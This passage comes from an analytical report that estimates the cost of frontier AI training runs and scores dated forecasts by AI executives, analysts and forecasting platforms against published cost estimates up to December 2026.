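For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu compared a year of research spending with the models released in the twelve months starting one quarter later, because a developer pays for a model's training months before its release. They took each model's FLOP from Epoch AI's database and converted it to dollars with the formula given earlier, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different prices and utilisation rates to see how much the result could vary.

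| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of all final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The remaining money went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what has worked for others and skip some experiments. MiniMax's spending fits that expectation, but Z.ai's does not.

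MiniMax's share for final runs also depends heavily on one product, the video model Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but that is too low because the research spending in the denominator still includes them. Z.ai's disclosed spending leaves out research on hardware it owns, so its true total is larger and its share for final runs is probably somewhat smaller.

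These are shares of spending. Experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting than final runs do, so final runs account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the dollars.

These shares give a rough idea of what Anthropic could have spent on Mythos. Suppose that half of its estimated $4.6 billion for late 2025 went to research. All the final runs of that half-year would then have cost about $220 million in total at OpenAI's share, or about $520 million at MiniMax's. For a single run to cost a billion dollars, Anthropic would have had to concentrate its computing on one model much more than any of the three companies did. The one-half figure is arbitrary, but even if the whole $4.6 billion had gone to research, final runs would have reached $1 billion in total only at MiniMax's share.

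### OpenAI's spending and the half-billion-dollar attempt

OpenAI has disclosed fewer figures. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had made at least two large training runs for GPT-5, then code-named Orion, and that the results had disappointed the company. The newspaper said a six-month run could cost around half a billion dollars in computing alone, based on public and private estimates.

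The half billion therefore covers only one attempt, and it leaves out staff and data. OpenAI later released Orion as GPT-4.5, which the hardware evidence suggests cost between $200 million and $750 million to train. The newspaper's figure falls inside that range and is close to Denain and Wu's total for all of OpenAI's final runs, though these estimates may share some sources. Two attempts at that price would cost $1 billion, but a failed attempt counts toward a model's development cost, not the cost of its final run.

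Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that went to research and a tenth of the research spending went to final training runs, those runs would cost $2.5 billion in total, about five times as much as in 2024. A single run would cost $1 billion if it took 40% of that total. GPT-4.5 may have taken a larger share of the 2024 total, since the central hardware estimate for it is $390 million out of about $480 million.

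The calculation makes a billion-dollar run at OpenAI plausible in 2026, but it has several weak points. A commitment covers customers' use as well as research, and OpenAI may now divide the money differently. Models released in the first months of 2026 came out of 2025's smaller budget. If OpenAI has gained as much from better methods as Anthropic has, it may also have had less reason to make its largest run much larger.

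### The claim of $3 billion to $5 billion

Jeetu Patel, the president of Cisco, put the cost of training a frontier model at $3 billion to $5 billion, much higher than any of these figures. He added that a developer has to earn $20 billion to $30 billion to recover the money, and that a newer model replaces each one within months, according to 华尔街见闻. He did not give a method. Cisco sells equipment to data centres and does not train models of this size, so his figure is an outsider's estimate.

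If Patel's figure covered only a final run on rented H100s, it would buy 2.1–3.6 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twenty times the limit that most of the year's Claude models stayed under. That interpretation is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's accounts. The $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026 would have paid for two or three models at that price, leaving little or nothing to serve the customers who brought in most of the revenue. The figure is more believable as a development cost that includes experiments, failed runs, data and staff.

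### Has any run cost $1 billion?

The capital cost of a training cluster has passed $1 billion. The cluster behind GPT-4 cost between $400 million and $1.6 billion, so OpenAI may have passed that mark as early as 2022. It had almost certainly done so by GPT-4.5, which used an estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. Each H100 needs about 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of networking, cooling and power conversion, so the cluster would have needed roughly 70 to 170 megawatts. At the 2026 price of $38 billion per gigawatt, a site of that size costs $2.6 billion to $6.4 billion.

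Two rough calculations suggest that the cost of developing a model has probably passed $1 billion. The first starts with the $490 million estimate for Grok 4 and applies ratios from Cottier and colleagues. Multiplying by 2.2 to include experiments, then dividing by hardware's 47–64% share of the total, gives $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. With their lowest ratio for experiments, 1.2, and the highest hardware share, the total is still about $920 million.

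The other calculation starts from OpenAI's $5 billion of research compute in 2024 and divides it among models in proportion to the cost of their final runs. GPT-4.5's share is about $4 billion using the hardware estimate, or a little over $900 million using the much lower estimate from test scores, excluding salaries. Some of the research also helped later models, so the amount assigned to GPT-4.5 depends on the accounting convention. Counting only experiments done solely for GPT-4.5 could give a figure below $1 billion.

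No public evidence shows that the rental cost of a final training run has reached $1 billion. The highest published estimate, for Grok 4, is less than half that, and Grok 3 would come to about $640 million if Epoch AI's FLOP figure for it is right. These estimates are uncertain enough that one of these runs could have cost $1 billion, but nothing indicates that it did. Anthropic's disclosure rules out most of its 2026 models under any ordinary assumption about utilisation, and its accounts make it unlikely that Mythos reached $1 billion.

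OpenAI and Google are more likely to have made a billion-dollar training run. A billion dollars would rent about 230,000 H100s for three months. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025 and that OpenAI may have had slightly more. Either company could have made such a run with a quarter of its chips or less, but neither has published the size of its largest run.

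The disclosures do not show that the amortised cost of a final run has reached $1 billion. The evidence for this is weaker still, because when rents are high, a company that owns its chips pays less for a run than one that rents them. A Google run worth $1 billion at market rents could have cost the company, which designs its own chips, well under that.

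## Predictions by the heads of AI companies

Dario Amodei has made the longest public series of dated forecasts about training costs. He gave four sets of figures between September 2023 and November 2024, and each time he predicted that a $10 billion model was one to three years away. No public estimate of the cost of a final training run has reached $1 billion for any model since then.

### Amodei's forecasts in order

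The earliest figures come from *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), an interview on the website of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Amodei said the most expensive models then cost about $100 million, give or take a factor of two. He expected models "on the order of $1B" from several companies in 2024, and models costing "several billion, perhaps even $10B" in 2025. His starting figure agrees with the outside estimate of $79 million for GPT-4. The forecast assumed that costs would grow up to tenfold a year, but the estimated rental cost grew about 2.2-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4.

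In April 2024 Amodei gave the journalist Ezra Klein a slightly slower schedule. He said that current models cost around $100 million, within a factor of two or three. Those in training, due later that year or early the next, were "closer in cost to $1 billion", and in 2025 and 2026 the cost would move "more towards $5 or $10 billion". He equated cost with the number of chips multiplied by the time they run, which "is essentially dollar value" because companies usually rent chips by the hour. The blog New Savanna (2024) reproduces the passage.

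This is the best-defined forecast in the series, because Amodei was plainly describing the rental cost of a run. Cottier and colleagues took him to mean amortised cost, which would make the forecast about twice as ambitious. At $2 per H100-hour, $5 billion rents 2.5 billion H100-hours, enough to run 1.1 million chips for three months. That is ten times the chip time Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

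Two months later Amodei spoke to Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, on Tangen's podcast, In Good Company. In the transcript, *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024), Amodei says that funding per model could go to "10 or a hundred billion" dollars, and that he thinks this will happen in "2025, 2026, maybe 2027". He saw a good chance of models that were better than most humans at most things if algorithms and chips kept improving too. When Tangen asked whether he expected a $10 billion model the following year, Amodei answered that training for models of that order "could start sometime in 2025". He was clearly talking about models and not data centres, but he didn't say whether the sum included experiments and failed attempts.

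In a November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei guessed that most of the leading companies were operating at "roughly 1 billion scale, plus or minus a factor of three". He expected a few billion dollars in 2025, perhaps more than $10 billion in 2026, and ambitions for "hundred billion dollar clusters" by 2027. Journalists have quoted this forecast in two incompatible ways.

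Over these fourteen months, the predicted date for a $10 billion training run slipped by about a year, from 2025 ("perhaps") to 2026 ("may"). In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalled an early forecast that models would keep improving even when they cost $100 million, $1 billion or $10 billion to train, "which now we're getting to". He did not say which of the three sums he meant.

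Amodei's 2026 statements are about computing capacity. In January he published an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he wrote that powerful AI could arrive within one to two years. Fortune (2026) reported that the essay also contained a prediction about cluster sizes by about 2027. Amodei used the prediction to argue that a company could run millions of copies of a model on the hardware that trained it, and he did not give a price.

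In February he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the industry would be spending "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029" on computing. He estimated that the industry was building perhaps 10–15 gigawatts in 2026, that this would roughly triple each year, to about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029, and that each gigawatt costs $10–15 billion a year. Those estimates imply spending of $3–4.5 trillion in 2029 but only $1–1.5 trillion in 2028. Including the capacity built in 2026 and 2027 raises the 2028 figure to roughly $2 trillion.

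He also gave Patel an example in which a company trains a model for $1 billion one year and spends $10 billion on the next. He called those numbers stylised, so they aren't a forecast, but they help explain what he may mean by the cost of training.

### Models, clusters or budgets

Fridman asked about the expense of "building bigger and bigger data centers". Amodei first described the scale at which companies were operating, then said that he was referring to models, either existing or in training. In the next sentence, he gave sums of money for 2025 and 2026 without saying what they would buy. He did not use the word "clusters" until he reached 2027. The figures for 2025 and 2026 can therefore be read as the cost of models, as the Marketing AI Institute read them, or as the cost of clusters, as in the Data Center Dynamics headline.

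If the sums refer to the cost of individual training runs, the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 were much too high. The largest known runs of 2025, Grok 4 at $490 million and Grok 3 at perhaps $640 million, cost far less than "a few billion". Nobody has published evidence of a run above $10 billion in 2026. OpenAI or Google could have kept one secret, but at $2 per H100-hour, a $10 billion run would have occupied about 2.3 million H100s for three months. That is close to the top of Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind's total computing capacity at the end of 2025.

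If the predicted sums are the prices of clusters, they were about right or too low. The cluster that trained GPT-4.5 in 2024 would cost $2.6–6.4 billion at 2026 building prices, so the prediction of "a few billion" had probably come true before 2025. A $10 billion cluster needs only about 260 megawatts. Nesov's guess for Anthropic's largest pretraining run was 300 megawatts, and the industry adds 10–15 gigawatts a year, so it has almost certainly built a site of that size.

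Amodei's prediction for 2027 is also ambiguous. Taken literally, he predicted only that companies would have the ambition to build $100 billion clusters, and the press had reported such a plan by OpenAI and Microsoft months before he spoke. But he added that he thought all of it would actually happen. If he meant that a $100 billion cluster would be finished, that is a much stronger prediction, and it has another year to come true.

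Amodei may have meant the cost of training to include everything a company spends on research compute, most of which goes on experiments. Neither news outlet considered this reading. In the conversation with Patel, he divided a company's computing into training and serving customers, and he used "training" and "research" almost interchangeably. For simplicity he assumed an even split, though he said that half was not exactly Anthropic's target. The following table applies the one-half share to Anthropic's compute bills.

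| Year | Amodei's figure in November 2024 | Most expensive known run | Half of Anthropic's compute bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $1 billion | $390 million (GPT-4.5) | $0.85 billion |
| 2025 | a few billion | $490–640 million (Grok 4, Grok 3) | $3.5 billion |
| 2026 | above $10 billion | no published estimate | $14 billion |

The last column fits surprisingly well. The fit is rough because the bills for 2024 and late 2025 are estimates, and the 2026 figure assumes that the fourth quarter costs as much as the third. It is also specific to Anthropic. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, which is outside the factor of three that Amodei allowed for most companies. Amodei knew Anthropic's budget when he spoke, and the simplest explanation for the match is that he was projecting it forward.

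Counting the research budget as the cost doesn't make the forecasts correct for single models. Anthropic releases several models a year, so even a $14 billion research budget would not mean that any one of them cost $14 billion. He also can't have meant the research budget in April 2024, when he defined cost as chips multiplied by time.

### Were billion-dollar models in training in 2024?

Amodei's claim to Klein is unusual because part of it was about the present. He said that models costing close to $1 billion were already in training, and as head of Anthropic he knew whether his company was training one.

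None of the models that Anthropic released in the following year cost close to $1 billion to train. Amodei later wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic gave Ethan Mollick the same range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. For these models, "closer to $1 billion" would be too high by a factor of twenty or more. According to Kaplan's disclosure, most new Claude models in 2026 still took less than 10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $140 million on rented H100s.

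Anthropic could have been training a larger model that it never sold. Claude 3 came in three sizes, and the largest, Opus, had no successor in the 3.5 generation. In November 2024, Amodei told Fridman that the plan was "still to have a Claude 3.5 Opus". The company never released a model under that name, and outsiders don't know how much training it received. A billion-dollar attempt is very unlikely, because it would have taken more than half of Anthropic's estimated compute spending for 2024, when the company was also serving customers and training the Sonnet models.

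However, Amodei did not say that the models were Anthropic's, and his claim is more accurate as a remark about the industry. OpenAI probably began training GPT-4.5 in May 2024, within weeks of the interview, and released it in February 2025, which fits "early next year". The central estimate of its hardware cost, $390 million, is within a factor of three of $1 billion and almost four times $100 million. Grok 3 also came out in February 2025 and may have cost more, but xAI's cluster was not yet running in April 2024.

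So Amodei was roughly right about one competitor and wrong if he meant his own company. His November statement that "most" leading companies were at the billion-dollar scale is harder to defend if he meant individual training runs. Anthropic's model at the time had cost tens of millions of dollars, and the largest version of Llama 3.1, then Meta's best model, had cost an estimated $170 million. These costs are another reason to think he meant budgets or clusters.

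### Other executives

Few other company heads have predicted when training runs would reach a given size, and those who did mostly used multiples or chip counts instead of dollars. In September 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the industry would be training models 1,000 times larger within three years, and that Inflection alone would reach 100 times the size of the frontier models of the time within 18 months. If "larger" refers to computation and GPT-4 is the baseline, the forecasts imply runs of 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP by March 2025 and 2.1 × 10^28 by September 2026. On rented H100s these would cost about $3 billion and $29 billion. The largest run with a published estimate, Grok 3, used about 22 times as much computation as GPT-4. Inflection stopped competing to build the largest models in March 2024, when Microsoft hired Suleyman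 and most of his staff.

Mark Zuckerberg told investors in July 2024 that Llama 4 would probably need almost ten times the computation of Llama 3. Epoch AI's computation estimate for Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest version, is only 1.4 times its figure for Llama 3.1 405B, and Meta never released Behemoth.

Elon Musk was more accurate with a shorter-term forecast. In July 2024, when xAI was already installing the hardware, he wrote that Grok 3 would come out at the end of the year after training on 100,000 H100s. xAI released it in February 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute corresponds to about four and a half months on that many chips.

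Sam Altman's best-known spending figure with a timeline is for construction. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate project and said they intended to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Like the cluster forecasts, this figure is of little use for estimating the cost of a single training run.

### The forecasts scored

The table below marks a forecast about runs as missed if no public estimate comes near it. An undisclosed run at OpenAI or Google could in principle change some of these results, most easily the one for "a few billion" in 2025. A run of that size would have needed about 700,000 H100s for three months.

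| Forecast | Deadline | Reading | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2023: about $1 billion, several companies | 2024 | Run | Missed; the nearest came out in February 2025 |
| Amodei, September 2023: several billion, perhaps $10 billion | 2025 | Run | Missed |
| Amodei, April 2024: models near $1 billion already in training | Early 2025 | Run, any company | Met, within a factor of three |
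| The same | Early 2025 | Run, Anthropic | Missed |
| Amodei, April 2024: $5–10 billion | 2026 | Run | Missed |
| Amodei, June 2024: training of a $10 billion model could start | 2025 | Run | Missed |
| Amodei, June 2024: $10 billion or $100 billion | 2027 | Run | Still open |
| Amodei, November 2024: a few billion | 2025 | Run | Missed |
| The same | 2025 | Cluster | Met |
| Amodei, November 2024: above $10 billion | 2026 | Run | Missed |
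| The same | 2026 | Cluster | Met |
| Amodei, November 2024: $100 billion clusters | 2027 | Plans to build | Met |
| The same | 2027 | Finished cluster | Still open |
| Amodei, March 2025: "getting to" $10 billion | None | Run | Cannot be judged |
| Amodei, January 2026: clusters for millions of copies | About 2027 | Cluster | Still open |
| Amodei, February 2026: multiple trillions a year | 2028 or 2029 | Industry's yearly spending | Still open |
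| Suleyman, September 2023: 100 times larger, at Inflection | March 2025 | Run, in FLOP | Missed |
| Suleyman, September 2023: 1,000 times larger | September 2026 | Run, in FLOP | Missed |
| Musk, July 2024: Grok 3 on 100,000 H100s | End of 2024 | Run, in chips | Missed by two months |
| Zuckerberg, July 2024: Llama 4 at almost ten times Llama 3 | Llama 4's release | Run, in FLOP | Missed |
| Altman and partners, January 2025: $500 billion | January 2029 | Construction | Still open |

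Several rows come from the same interview, and Amodei's forecasts build on one another, so counting the misses overstates the independent evidence. The size of the misses is more informative. For 2025, Amodei named figures between "a few billion" and $10 billion, but the highest published estimate is about $500 million.

### Do executives inflate the numbers?

A chief executive who is raising money has reason to name large sums, because they make the next funding round look necessary and make competing look unaffordable to potential rivals. Klein responded to Amodei's figures by saying that few players could pay for such models.

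The interviews give this suspicion some support. Anjney Midha, who conducted the 2023 interview, is an investor whom Amodei had called when he was starting Anthropic to say he needed about $500 million. Tangen manages one of the world's largest investment funds. When he pointed out that Anthropic did not have $10 billion to spend on a model, Amodei replied that it had raised a little over $8 billion so far and was "always interested". Amodei told both investors that $10 billion models might come or start training in 2025. He told Klein "2025 and 2026" and Fridman "2026", and neither of them was a potential backer. The $100 billion model came up only in the interview with Tangen.

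Four interviews are too few to prove much. Forecast dates can slip for innocent reasons, and an executive who was simply overconfident about scaling would have produced much the same record.

Anthropic's incentives have also changed since its chief executive gave his high figures, because a company about to sell shares to the public benefits from appearing frugal. In late 2025, Fortune described Anthropic as growing without spending nearly as much as some of its rivals, partly because it said it had found ways to train and run models more efficiently. It was on course to use $2.8 billion more cash that year than it took in, so a $10 billion training run in the same year is hard to imagine. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic's recent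 low figures therefore deserve some of the same suspicion as the earlier high ones. The compute bills in its prospectus are more reliable than either, because securities law punishes false statements there.

The usual defence of executives' forecasts is that executives know about budgets, chip orders and training plans that outsiders cannot see. Anthropic writes that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs". The record partly supports this defence. Amodei's figures match the growth of his company's research spending, and he was right about clusters when a forecast of tenfold growth in two years sounded extravagant. Musk's forecast for Grok 3 also depended on knowing what xAI had ordered.

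But knowing the budget was not enough to predict how a company would divide it. Denain and Wu found that final runs took between 10% and 23% of research compute at the three companies they studied. At those shares, a company with a research budget of $10 billion would spend $1–2.3 billion on all its final runs in a year. A forecast that treated the whole budget as the cost of one model would therefore be at least four times too high, and further off if the company made several large runs.

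The division also changed after Amodei made most of these forecasts. Reinforcement learning gave companies a way to improve a model without a larger pretraining run. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) illustrates this with figures from Kaplan. GPT-4.5 was better than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at the end of pretraining, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and GPT-4.5 scored 137. In November 2024, Amodei told Fridman that the reinforcement-learning phase was getting larger and that reasoning models might solve the shortage of training text. He did not lower his cost figures in response, perhaps because he expected companies to spend the same money anyway.

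Self-interest may have pushed the forecasts up, but confusing a research budget with the cost of training one model, and expecting pretraining to take most of the money, would be enough to produce errors of about the same size. Executives have inside knowledge, so their forecasts of total spending or of a cluster under construction are worth taking seriously, but their forecasts of the cost of a single run have been poor when made more than a year ahead.

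### What could still happen by the end of 2027

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. The announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), gives better security for the model's weights and better alignment as the main reasons, and says that no incident prompted the delay. A run that starts in January and lasts three to six months would end between April and July, leaving time for reinforcement learning and a release in 2027, so the delay alone does not settle any of the forecasts for that year.

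At Nesov's guess of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the run would cost about $2.1 billion on rented H100s. In his reply to backslashN, he said that before Anthropic's disclosure he had expected 6 × 10^27 FLOP in an 8-bit format, which would cost about $4.2 billion at the same hourly price. If the lower guess is right, the run could be Anthropic's first to pass $1 billion in rental cost, two to three years after Amodei expected several companies to reach that level.

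A $10 billion run, the smaller of the two sums Amodei mentioned to Tangen, would need nearly five times as much computation as Nesov's guess on the same chips. A company that owns newer hardware would need about 4.7 gigawatts for three months or 2.4 gigawatts for six. Amodei expects the industry to build 30–40 gigawatts in 2027, so the electricity and chips could exist. But a company would have to reserve a very large part of its capacity for one model, and none is known to have done anything similar. Anthropic's delay does not bind OpenAI, Google or xAI, so one of them might try it, but it looks unlikely.

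A $100 billion training run in 2027 is close to impossible. A three-month run would need 47 gigawatts, which is more than Amodei expects the whole industry to build that year. A year-long run would need 12 gigawatts, all of which would have to be ready in January.

The $100 billion cluster has better prospects. It needs about 2.6 gigawatts, less than a tenth of the capacity Amodei expects the industry to add in 2027. However, one company would have to finish the whole cluster and connect it as a single system.

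Amodei now wants AI development to go more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. He still opposes a halt, but Anthropic described its six-week delay as a minimum, and a longer delay would leave less of 2027 for the run and for any larger one after it.

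## Extrapolations by analysts and forecasting platforms

Analysts outside the AI companies cannot see budgets or chip orders, so they forecast from the costs of models already released. The simplest method needs only a starting cost and a yearly growth rate:

years until target = ln(target ÷ starting cost) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

If a training run costs $100 million today and that cost triples every year, a $1 billion run is ln(10) ÷ ln(3), or about 2.1, years away, where ln is the natural logarithm. Analysts estimate the growth rate by plotting past costs against release dates. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the cost by ten, steady growth appears as a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate.

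### The 2024 trend line

The most detailed forecast of this kind comes from Cottier and colleagues. They started with the 796 notable models in Epoch AI's database, kept the 276 that were released between October 2015 and December 2023 and had a training compute estimate, and then selected the 41 that ranked in the top ten by compute at release. A line fitted to the amortised costs of those 41 models rises 2.4-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Individual models scatter widely around the line, which accounts for only 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost.

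To estimate when a training run would cost $1 billion, they started from GPT-4, the most expensive model they had priced, at $40 million in March 2023. A billion dollars is 25 times as much, and costs growing 2.4-fold a year would reach it in 3.7 years, in November 2026. Growth of 2.9-fold a year moves the date forward to March 2026, and 2.0-fold moves it back to November 2027. They concluded that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

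The researchers thought the milestone might come even sooner, because rental estimates were higher than amortised ones and press reports also suggested higher costs.

In early December 2026, the trend line is at $1.05 billion. Growth rates at the two ends of the interval would give $530 million and $2.1 billion. The highest published estimate for any run is still $490 million, for Grok 4, just below that range. The forecast has four weeks left, and a model already on sale may yet be shown to have cost more, since no research group has estimated the cost of GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Mythos. On present evidence, the forecast will miss its date. The highest estimate is about half the predicted cost, whereas Amodei's figure for 2026, read as the cost of a run, was at least twenty times too high.

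The trend line looked too low in mid-2025. It projected a cost of about $305 million for July, but Grok 4 cost $490 million, slightly more than even 2.9-fold annual growth would have produced. A forecaster who restarted the line from Grok 4 would have expected a $1 billion run in spring 2026 and a $1.7 billion run by that December. No known run comes close to either figure, so restarting from Grok 4 would have made the forecast worse.

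Grok 4 was ahead of the trend in amortised cost but behind it in rental cost. Cottier and colleagues found that rental costs had grown 2.5-fold a year. Starting from GPT-4's $79 million, that rate gives about $660 million by July 2025, a third more than the estimate for Grok 4, and $1 billion by December 2025. A forecast based on rental costs would have failed a year ago.

### A slower line from 2023

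Ben Cottier had made an earlier attempt on his own in *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, which Epoch AI published in early 2023. The training costs of the 124 systems it covers had grown by half an order of magnitude, or about threefold, a year. For his long-range projection he chose a much slower rate of 0.2 orders of magnitude, or 1.6-fold, a year. In *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning*, a forum version of the same study, he started from $380 million in 2025 and projected that in 2040 the cost of the largest run would pass $233 billion, or 1% of American GDP in 2021. His 90% interval for the date ran from 2033 to 2062.

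At that rate, the largest run reaches $1 billion in about 2027, $10 billion in about 2032 and $100 billion in about 2037. So far, this projection has been the closest to actual costs. Its 2025 figure of $380 million is not far below Grok 4's cost, though it implies only about $600 million for 2026. However, Cottier's range for 2025 ran from $55 million to $1.5 billion, so the actual cost was likely to fall inside it. He warned readers to be cautious about extending the growth rates into the future, and soon removed the extrapolated lines from his charts so that nobody would take them for reliable predictions.

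### The CNAS projections

Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, took a different route to almost the same growth rate. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had few direct figures for cost, so he derived its growth from two other trends. Compute for the largest models was doubling every 7.0 months, and the computing that a dollar buys was doubling every 25.2 months. Developers have to pay for the difference:

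1 ÷ 7.0 − 1 ÷ 25.2 ≈ 1 ÷ 9.7

Costs therefore double every 9.7 months, or grow 2.36-fold a year. Scharre started from $50 million for GPT-4 in 2022, the year its training ended. He also made a tapered projection, in which the doubling time lengthens by 1.5 months each year, because he expected growth to slow as costs approached the tens of billions of dollars that a large company can spend. The table compares both projections with central estimates for the most expensive known runs. Scharre did not list the 2025 figures or the tapered figure for 2026, so those come from his formulas.

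| Year | Constant growth | Tapered growth | Most expensive known run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $280 million | $220 million | $390 million (GPT-4.5) |
| 2025 | $660 million | $410 million | $490 million (Grok 4) |
| 2026 | $1.5 billion | $720 million | no higher estimate |
| 2027 | $3.6 billion | $1.2 billion | |
| 2030 | $50 billion | $4.3 billion | |

Both projections did well for two years. They diverge in 2026, when the tapered one is closer to what is publicly known. Scharre called the 1.5 months arbitrary and said that neither projection was a prediction. The reason he gave for a slowdown doesn't match what happened. The record cost of a training run stopped rising at half a billion dollars, far below the spending limits he had in mind, while the companies' total spending on computing kept growing fast.

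### How many models would pass 10^26 FLOP

A forecast of the number of large models draws on more evidence than a forecast of the largest one, which depends on a single model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, it projected about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one.

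Epoch's researchers estimated the total computation used in each year's largest training run by multiplying the purchase price of its hardware by the computing power each dollar buys and by the length of the run. They assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest one much as they had been since 2010, adjusted the number of models near the top, and drew each year's models at random from that distribution. In the median scenario, the hardware for the largest run cost $3 billion at the start of 2025, and its price rises about threefold a year to $200 billion in 2030. If the cluster costs twenty times as much as the run, as it did for GPT-4, the 2030 run itself would cost about $10 billion.

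When the researchers tested a simplified version on data up to 2022, it missed the number of new models in 2024 by an average of five across four thresholds. With data up to 2019, the average miss was 8.5.

The forecast of thirty models by January 2027 now looks much too high. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the number at two in April 2025. Grok 4 followed in July, but Epoch doesn't count a reasoning model separately if it was built on an earlier model, so Grok 4 counts only if xAI pretrained it from scratch. Nearly all the rest would have to come from the following year and a half. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models stayed below the threshold, so it can have contributed only a few.

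The forecast cannot be scored exactly because it covers only models whose compute outsiders can estimate. A low count of models may result from developers' secrecy as well as from smaller training runs.

The assumption about the largest run also seems to have been wrong. In the median scenario, training compute grows 4.6-fold a year from Grok 3, reaching about 8 × 10^27 FLOP by January 2027. That is more than five times Nesov's guess for the run Anthropic plans to start that month. Epoch's researchers had acknowledged that nobody yet knew how using more compute to run models would affect spending on training them.

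Kumar and Manning instead started with the whole industry's computing. They assumed that this total would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, then 30% in 2027 and 2028. They projected 45 to 148 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. Epoch's median projection reaches 80 about a year earlier.

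Their 40% share for released models is probably far too high. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and research is only part of what a company uses its chips for. A smaller share would leave the industry less compute for large runs, so fewer of them would pass the threshold.

### Questions on forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms publish questions with written rules for settling them, and members of the public estimate the probabilities. On Manifold, they do this by betting play money. At one point, bettors on Manifold's *How many billion dollar AI training runs will occur in 2024?* put the probability at 60% for none, 23% for one or two, and 17% for three or more. To count, a run had to finish in 2024 and require at least $1 billion of new spending on that model, including hardware, staff, data and electricity.

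No 2024 training run has a published computing cost of $1 billion, so "none" is the best-supported answer. But the question's rules describe something closer to development cost, and GPT-4.5 is hard to classify by that measure. One commenter expected the question to be "pretty hard to resolve objectively" because companies hide their costs, and another asked whether a failed attempt and a restart would count as one run or two. The answer could determine whether GPT-4.5's total reached $1 billion, because OpenAI reportedly needed at least two large attempts to train it.

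A later Manifold question, *Will any frontier-class model training run be announced with >$1B total compute*, has narrower rules. It requires a disclosure or credible report, by the end of 2026, that the computing for a single run cost more than $1 billion. The probability was 55% in May 2026, but hardly anyone had traded, so it is weak evidence of what forecasters believed. A calculation by Epoch AI from a disclosed FLOP count and market prices for chips would count as proof. Developers rarely disclose FLOP counts, so the question could resolve to "no" even if a company completed a billion-dollar run.

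The rules also accept published costs from credible sources at face value, so someone could cite the $3–5 billion that Cisco's president gave as the cost of training a frontier model. With less than four weeks left, "no" is much more likely.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* asks whether anyone will use at least 10^27 FLOP to train one model before 1 June 2027, which would cost about $1.4 billion on rented H100s. Setting the threshold in FLOP avoids arguments over prices, but the question is resolved by developers' statements or Epoch AI's estimates, so it still depends on what developers reveal. Metaculus' *AI Training and Compute* is a series of 23 questions that covers cost, the availability of compute, and the size and architecture of models.

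### What forecasters expected in 2022

In a 2022 tournament about threats to humanity, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people how much would be spent on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Eighty of them were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on earlier questions, and the others were experts. Hadshar reports median answers of $35 million from the superforecasters and $60 million from the experts.

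Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 that August, so the superforecasters' estimate for 2024 was probably already too low, but GPT-4 was still secret. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 for about $390 million, roughly eleven times the superforecasters' median and more than six times the experts'.

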